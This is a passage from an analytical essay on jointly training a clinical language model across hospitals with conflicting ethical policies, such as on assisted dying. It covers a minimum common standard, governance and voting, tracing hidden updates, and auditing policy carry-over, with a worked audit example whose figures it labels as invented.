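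Suppose a physician at B supports assisted dying and asks the model to name a willing provider for a patient. The model should follow B's rule and decline, since B is responsible for what its assistant supplies. But the physician may also have duties to the regulator that B's policy doesn't mention. The model should state both the hospital's rule and the professional duty, so that the physician doesn't assume the hospital's rule is all the law requires. If a physician at A objects to assisted dying, the model should still explain to the patient how to request an assessment, and the physician can decline to take part.

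The O'Neill ruling supports part of this division. It gives doctors no constitutional right to provide assisted dying wherever they work, so a hospital can limit what they do there. It doesn't imply that the hospital can decide what they believe or tell them to mislead a patient.

A hospital has a much weaker case for binding patients to its standard when the standard requires treatment that the patient refuses. The Catholic directives require tube feeding in principle for permanently unconscious patients, and Catholic hospitals will not honour an advance directive that goes against Catholic teaching. Suppose a patient in this condition had refused tube feeding in an advance directive, and the family asks the model whether the hospital will respect it. The argument from conscience covers a hospital that declines to perform an act, but feeding an unwilling patient is an act, and this patient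 can no longer leave. The model should tell the family clearly what the hospital's policy is, inform them of any legal right to refuse, and explain how to request a transfer or a review. It should not present continued feeding as settled.

The argument also fits rationing rules badly. A hospital with too few ventilators isn't refusing to take part in anything, and patients who arrive by ambulance have no chance to compare guidelines. They can reasonably demand a fair rule that gives them the same chance of treatment as similar patients nearby. Hospitals in one area therefore have a reason to share a triage rule in a shortage, and institutional identity alone doesn't justify keeping separate ones.

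### What a common floor could contain

A common floor is the set of requirements that every hospital's version of the model must meet. It should be narrow enough for hospitals with different missions to accept, but it must protect patients who don't share their hospital's mission. Four requirements stand out as candidates.

The floor should start with **legal duties**, but it can't list one set for everyone because the law varies by place. Ontario's rule on referral would be wrong in British Columbia. The floor must therefore require each version to follow the law where the patient is, and never let local policy override it. Critics invoked antidiscrimination law, for example, against White and Lo's ventilator guideline. But the floor must require more than legality. The O'Neill ruling lets Providence require a transfer, and a hospital could comply with it while telling patients very little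 about what the transfer involves. The ruling could also be overturned on appeal in 2027.

A shared minimum standard for **emergency care** has strong support, because a patient in an emergency can't safely go elsewhere or take time to learn about a hospital's mission. In the United States, a 1986 federal law requires hospitals that have emergency departments and accept Medicare, the public insurance for older people, to examine anyone who arrives and to stabilise an emergency or arrange a suitable transfer. But hospitals may disagree about which treatments count as emergency care, particularly when a pregnancy complication threatens a woman's life. A workable minimum would require the model to call staff immediately, to name any treatment that clinicians generally regard as necessary to prevent death or serious injury, and never to delay that information because the hospital bans the treatment.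 Some questions would still be left to each hospital, such as whether an old decision against resuscitation still applies, which staff need to know before the patient's heart stops.

**Accurate clinical facts** should be the easiest requirement to agree on, since no hospital's mission depends on misinforming patients. They must cover the consequences of the hospital's own rule as well as the disease and its treatment. If a patient at B asks about moving elsewhere for an assisted death, the model should explain how long the journey takes, whether staff may need to sedate the patient, and that a sedated patient may not wake up to say goodbye. Saying only that transfers are routine would be accurate but would leave out information that O'Neill's family would have wanted beforehand.

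Wording also matters. Skolrood rejected "forced transfer" as a loaded term and used "MAiD transfer" instead, while Magennis and Carlson argue that patients who accept an imposed condition have not chosen it. The model can avoid both terms by saying that the patient would have to move to another facility because the hospital doesn't allow assisted dying on its premises. Factual claims can also reflect a hospital's standard without showing it, as in the earlier example of a brain injury that looks hopeless because one hospital withdraws treatment early. A floor that requires accuracy won't be enough to reveal this unless someone compares outcomes across hospitals.

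The most useful addition is **disclosure that an institutional rule shaped the answer**, because it lets a patient distinguish a limit set by the hospital from one set by medicine or law. It would be sensible to require this only for rules that exclude, delay or add conditions to legal care that some other hospitals provide, since routine rules such as visiting hours don't need a notice. The requirement would cover B's ban, as well as rules like those at some Flemish hospitals that required extra palliative care before euthanasia. In the Flemish case, the model would have to say that the hospital, not the law, imposes the condition. Few of the Flemish hospitals routinely gave patients their written positions, so some hospitals may resist disclosure.

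The patients Cardus has in mind, who want a place where nobody raises assisted dying, could also object. The model can accommodate them, and still follow B's rule against referral, by disclosing in two steps. When a patient at B asks about options, it can first say that the hospital's policy excludes some legal end-of-life options, and offer to say which. The patient can decline. If the patient asks, the model answers directly that assisted dying is legal for people who meet the criteria, that B does not provide it or refer patients for it, and that staff will help with a safe transfer if the patient finds another provider.

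## Who decides what the shared model may contain, and how it is checked

A common floor protects patients only if the hospitals adopt it and someone checks that the model meets it. Before training starts, the hospitals have to agree on what the floor contains, which topics each hospital decides alone, how votes count, who may change a local rule, and what happens when a hospital leaves. They will find little guidance, since only 16 of the 38 studies in the systematic review *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics* explicitly discussed governance. Nine called for ethicists, clinicians, data scientists and patient representatives to work together, but few explained how.

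### The floor and the local topics

The hospitals could require unanimity for every item on the floor. No hospital would have to follow a rule it rejects, which fits Engelhardt's principle of permission. But one hospital could block a rule that protects patients, such as the duty to disclose when an institutional rule shaped an answer. A majority vote removes this veto but lets the larger group write its own standard into the floor, for example by making referral compulsory. As a compromise, the hospitals could require unanimity for the founding text and three-quarters of the votes for later additions, and give outvoted hospitals time to leave before an addition takes effect.

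The floor exists to protect patients, but they have no vote under any of these rules. That is a good reason to give their representatives a vote in setting the floor, even if each hospital keeps control of its local rules.

The agreement needs a default for questions above the floor. One option is to give the same answer everywhere unless a hospital asks for an exception. The hospital must then justify the exception, so rules that survive only through neglect should disappear. The other option is to let each hospital decide contested topics unless all of them agree to share an answer. This protects a small hospital from the majority, but the model may also preserve rules that nobody would defend. The first default suits procedures, such as how long a resuscitation decision lasts, and the second suits acts that a hospital forbids on moral grounds.

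### Voting weights

As with rewards, weighting votes by data would favour the largest hospitals. Giving each hospital one vote would protect small hospitals but favour chains. Allocating votes by number of patients would treat patients equally, but it would give little influence to a remote town with a single hospital, where patients have the fewest alternatives.

Quadratic voting lets a hospital concentrate its influence on the issues that matter most to it. Each hospital gets a set number of credits, and casting $v$ votes on an issue uses $v^2$ of them. With 100 credits, hospital B could cast ten votes on referral, or five on each of four issues. *FedPoP* (2025) mentions FedQV, which uses quadratic voting instead of averaging to combine model updates. For votes on rules, the agreement would have to define who counts as one voter, because ten hospitals in a chain with 100 credits each could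 cast 100 votes on one issue, but a single owner with the same 1,000 credits could cast only 31.

No formula for combining the hospitals' votes is neutral. Chandak and colleagues make the same point about panels of AI models, where choosing the models and weighting their votes are value judgements. The choice of formula matters less if contested values stay out of the shared parameters, because the hospitals then have fewer values to vote on.

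### Changing a local rule

When hospital B changes one of its local rules, it seems better for B to decide the content and for the federation to test only whether the new version still meets the floor. Requiring the federation to approve every change would also catch breaches of the floor, but it would let A vote on a standard that only B holds. If B's rules are in the prompt or a private adapter, changing them does not alter the model at A.

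Within the hospital, a single official can act quickly when the law changes, while an ethics committee is slower but more likely to notice a mistake. The hospital could therefore let one named official suspend a rule immediately, but let only the committee adopt a replacement. While the rule is suspended, the assistant would pass questions about it to staff. The technician who edits the policy text should not also decide what it says. A log should record the old and new wording, the date, who approved the change and the results of the new tests.

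### Joining and leaving

Fenoglio, Nieroda and colleagues (2026) observe in *Admission Mechanisms for Scalable Federated Health Data Collaboration* that pilots work with a fixed group of organisations, while a lasting service has to admit new ones without losing its governance arrangements. A new hospital can also turn a settled question into a conflict case. Adding a fourth hospital to a federation of three raises the number of pairs whose standards may conflict from three to six.

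*Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* recommends a written agreement that covers, among other things, which rights and obligations continue after a member leaves. According to *The future of digital health with federated learning*, each participant can revoke access to its data. Revoking access stops further training on the data but doesn't remove what the shared model has already learned from it.

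A departing hospital should be able to take its policy texts, test cases and private adapter. The adapter works only with the shared parameters, so the agreement should say whether the hospital may keep a copy of them. The remaining hospitals could keep what the model learned from the departing member, since they may rely on that medical knowledge and retraining is expensive. Or they could retrain from a version saved before the hospital joined, which would remove the influence of a standard that no current member holds. A reasonable rule is to retrain only if tests show that the departing hospital's policy still appears in the model's answers at other hospitals.

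### The Nordic-Baltic network

Between 2022 and 2025, nine institutions in Finland, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Estonia built a federation to train clinical language models in several languages. Peltonen and Chomutare, who worked on the project, argue in *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth* (2026) that its success depended more on governance and trust than on algorithms. The partners spent weeks on firewall settings and months on a common model and a code of conduct. They also found that different professions meant different things by "data quality". Hospitals that disagree about assisted dying should expect similar trouble with "referral" and define the term before training begins.

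Peltonen and Chomutare warn that institutions with more computing power may come to dominate such networks, and that nobody has settled who owns a jointly trained model. They recommend three tiers of membership, in which full partners contribute to all parts of a project and others take on narrower tasks. This is sensible for technical work, but the tiers should not determine votes on values, because a hospital with one graphics card has as much at stake in a rule on referral as a hospital with a large computing cluster. Their article is a commentary by two participants, and it doesn't compare projects that prepared as they recommend with projects that did not.

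*A roadmap for federated learning projects using health data*, a more detailed plan from the same collaboration by Kommusaar, Elunurm and colleagues, recommends that every site accept a training task before it runs and that the project log these approvals locally and centrally. B could then refuse a task that trains the shared parameters on preferences about assisted dying. But B would not learn from the approval process what the other hospitals' data contain. Kommusaar and colleagues developed the roadmap with seven experts and 11 other stakeholders, and have not yet tested it in a real deployment.

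*FederatedHealth*, from the Norwegian Centre for E-health Research, describes the network's two tasks as finding medical implants in patients' notes, because some implants make an MRI scan dangerous, and detecting harmful drug reactions. These tasks did not involve conflicting clinical values, since whether a patient has a pacemaker, for example, does not depend on the hospital's mission. The roadmap warns that conflicting views about a model's purpose could derail a project. A and B would need an agreement that lets them train together while such a conflict continues.

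### A framework for academic medical centers

McWeeney (2026), in *A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance*, draws on early experience with a federated network of the US National Cancer Institute. The framework rates the data and the model separately as high or low risk. A language model that learns from health records and supports clinical decisions is high risk on both counts, so it needs the fullest review:

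- A governance committee with representatives from the sites checks that the model suits its intended use.
- Before training, reviewers test whether the method works consistently across sites, treats groups fairly, memorises patient records or is vulnerable to attack.
- Security staff review who may change the code, see the data or run a training task.
- Reviewers repeat similar tests on the trained model before anyone uses it.

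Values appear in the framework only in the general aim that projects should fit "the institution's mission and values". It has no procedure for institutions whose missions conflict, and some of its advice would need to change for such cases. If reviewers used a single answer key to test consistency across sites, a model that correctly followed hospital B's policy at hospital B could fail. McWeeney also suggests that the site with the most mature AI governance could lead the evaluation for everyone. This makes sense for security, but where ethical standards conflict, that site would judge the others by its own.

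### Hidden updates

Hospitals often have good reason to hide their updates from the server, since an update can reveal text from the records used to compute it. Secure aggregation lets the server compute only the total of the updates. If training at A raises a parameter by 0.6, training at B lowers it by 0.4 and training at C raises it by 0.1, the server gets only the total, +0.3. If the model then moves towards A's policy on assisted dying, the total doesn't show whether A, C or both moved it.

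*FedAttr* (Zhang, Guo and Huang, 2026) recovers some of this information. The server requests the total update from a random group of hospitals that includes A, and from another random group that doesn't. Over several such pairs, the other hospitals' updates roughly cancel, so the difference approximates A's update. A detector then compares the shared model with and without this estimated update. This is necessary because the shared model already contains traces from earlier rounds, which would otherwise make every hospital look responsible.

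In Zhang and colleagues' main test, three of ten simulated participants trained on text with a watermark, a hidden pattern that a detector can recognise. After five rounds, the method identified all three and flagged nobody wrongly. When the participants' data differed strongly, it found only 67% of those responsible. Hospitals with conflicting standards probably resemble this harder case. Tracing values would also require replacing the watermark detector with a score on conflict cases, which the researchers did not test.

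The method gives up some privacy because it estimates an individual hospital's update. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on this leakage, but their proof assumes that all participants' data come from the same distribution, which would not hold for A and B. The method also can't work privately with only three hospitals, because the smaller of the two groups would contain a single hospital, and the group's total would be that hospital's update.

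Other systems aim to catch misconduct. *VeilFL* (2026) adds a way to hold registered members accountable for their submissions, but it never opens the submissions it accepts. A hospital that trains honestly on its own policy could send a valid update that still shifts the shared model's values.

The hospitals could let an independent auditor see every update. This would make it easier to trace a shift in the model's values, but the hospitals would have to trust the auditor with sensitive information. Or they could keep the updates hidden and, after each round, remove all private adapters and policy texts and test the shared model on cases where their standards conflict. The second option seems a better starting point. It can't identify the hospital responsible for a shift, but the federation often won't need to know, because the hospitals can return to an earlier version and take the contested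 preferences out of joint training.

### An audit with three hospitals

To check the finished model, auditors can ask the same questions under each hospital's setting, meaning its policy text, its private adapter or both. They then score every answer against every hospital's standard. All the figures in this example are invented. Hospitals A, B and C share a model, and the auditors have 100 questions:

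- On 60 questions, all three hospitals accept the same answers.
- On 30, A and C accept the same answers, and B accepts only different ones.
- On 10, each hospital accepts only answers that the other two reject.

The last 40 questions are the conflict cases. Each hospital writes its list of acceptable answers before the test, and the auditors keep the questions away from the people who train the model. The model answers all 100 questions in each of three settings, and each of the 300 answers is scored against the three hospitals' standards, for 900 scores in total. The first table shows how many of the 100 answers in each setting are acceptable to each hospital, with the result for a perfect model in brackets.

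| Setting | Acceptable to A | Acceptable to B | Acceptable to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 98 (100) | 59 (60) | 89 (90) |
| Hospital B | 68 (60) | 89 (100) | 66 (60) |
| Hospital C | 93 (90) | 59 (60) | 92 (100) |

The compliance rates, on the diagonal, are 98% at A, 89% at B and 92% at C. High rates off the diagonal are not necessarily a problem, since A and C agree on 90 questions. But at hospital C, more answers are acceptable to A than to C itself, which the conflict cases explain.

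| Setting | Compliance on conflict cases | Carry-over from A | Carry-over from B | Carry-over from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 39 of 40 (97.5%) | – | 0 of 40 | 0 of 10 |
| Hospital B | 29 of 40 (72.5%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | – | 6 of 40 (15%) |
| Hospital C | 33 of 40 (82.5%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 0 of 40 | – |

On the ten questions where A and C disagree, the model used at C answers according to A's policy five times and C's only four. C's overall compliance rate is still 92% because the two hospitals usually agree. At B, six of the wrong answers are acceptable to both A and C, so they count towards carry-over from each.

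If the hospitals require 95% compliance and allow 1% carry-over, only A passes. The auditors could then repeat the conflict cases without any policy text or private adapter. If the model still gives A's answers, its shared parameters are biased towards A, and the settings at B and C are too weak to override that bias. If it doesn't, the auditors should check whether the system loaded the wrong hospital's policy.

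### What zero violations can show

The zeros in A's row are weaker evidence than they look. If a model breaks a rule at a true rate $p$, the chance of seeing no violations in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. For a true rate of 1% and 300 tests, this is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049.$$

A model that breaks the rule once in every 100 answers would pass 300 tests without a violation about one time in 20. By the usual 95% standard, a clean result therefore does not rule out a true violation rate of about 1%. At that rate, a hospital's assistant that answered 2,000 questions on contested topics in a year would break the rule about 20 times.

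If $n$ tests find no violations, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, though this rule of thumb overstates the upper bound for small $n$. An exact calculation puts the bound at about 7% for the 40 cases in A's row and 26% for the 10. A met the 1% limit in the test, but the test was far too small to show that its true rate of carry-over is that low.

To support a 1% limit, the auditors need about 300 conflict cases for each direction of carry-over between two hospitals. That means 1,800 answers for three hospitals, which have six such directions, and 27,000 for ten hospitals, which have 90, although one answer can sometimes count for several directions.

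The tests also have to be independent. Asking one question 300 times would not be enough, because models tend to repeat the same recommendation, and rewording the question would help only a little. Scoring mistakes weaken the result further. If the judge misses 30% of violations, as the better checker in Liu and colleagues' study did, the true violation rate could be as high as about 1.4% even if 300 tests find none.

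### Value labels

Patients and clinicians need a shorter summary than an audit table. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* describes a proposal, led by Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, to label clinical AI with its priorities, such as saving money, respecting patients' choices or treating aggressively. Basu compares these "Values In the Model" labels to nutrition labels on food. The labels would separate values about the care of an individual patient from values about allocating resources, including those that follow from a business model.

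Basu's small experiment suggests that one label per model would be too crude. With no stated patient preference, GPT-5.2 rated its recommendation 4 out of 5 for aggressiveness in the heart case but 3 in the cancer case. A label would therefore need separate entries for different areas of medicine. (Nobody had checked these ratings against clinicians' judgements.)

Labels could also suggest more precision than the data support. Chandak and colleagues tested whether each decision-maker weighted the four principles of medical ethics unequally, and found insufficient evidence that two of the 12 models and 14 of the 25 physicians did. A label that ranked the principles for those two models might reflect only noise. Any label would also need updating with each new version of the model. According to Basu, the group behind the proposal concluded that no existing organisation combines the expertise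 in AI, medicine and ethics needed to manage the labels.

A label for the shared model would describe its default values, but patients at each hospital use that hospital's version, so each hospital would need its own label. In Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions — But For Whom?*, Kohane supports tuning models to local clinical values, which would increase the number of versions that need labels. He is also comparing models with decisions made in different communities, including rural India and cities in China and the United States.

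Even an accurate label for B's version might not help a patient if it listed only broad values. A patient who read "gives high priority to autonomy" would not know whether B offers assisted dying or helps with transfers. A more useful label would list the legal treatments that B's rules exclude, the dates of the policy and the model version, and the compliance rate on conflict cases. It should also give the number of conflict cases tested, because "no violations found" is much weaker evidence after 10 tests than after 300.
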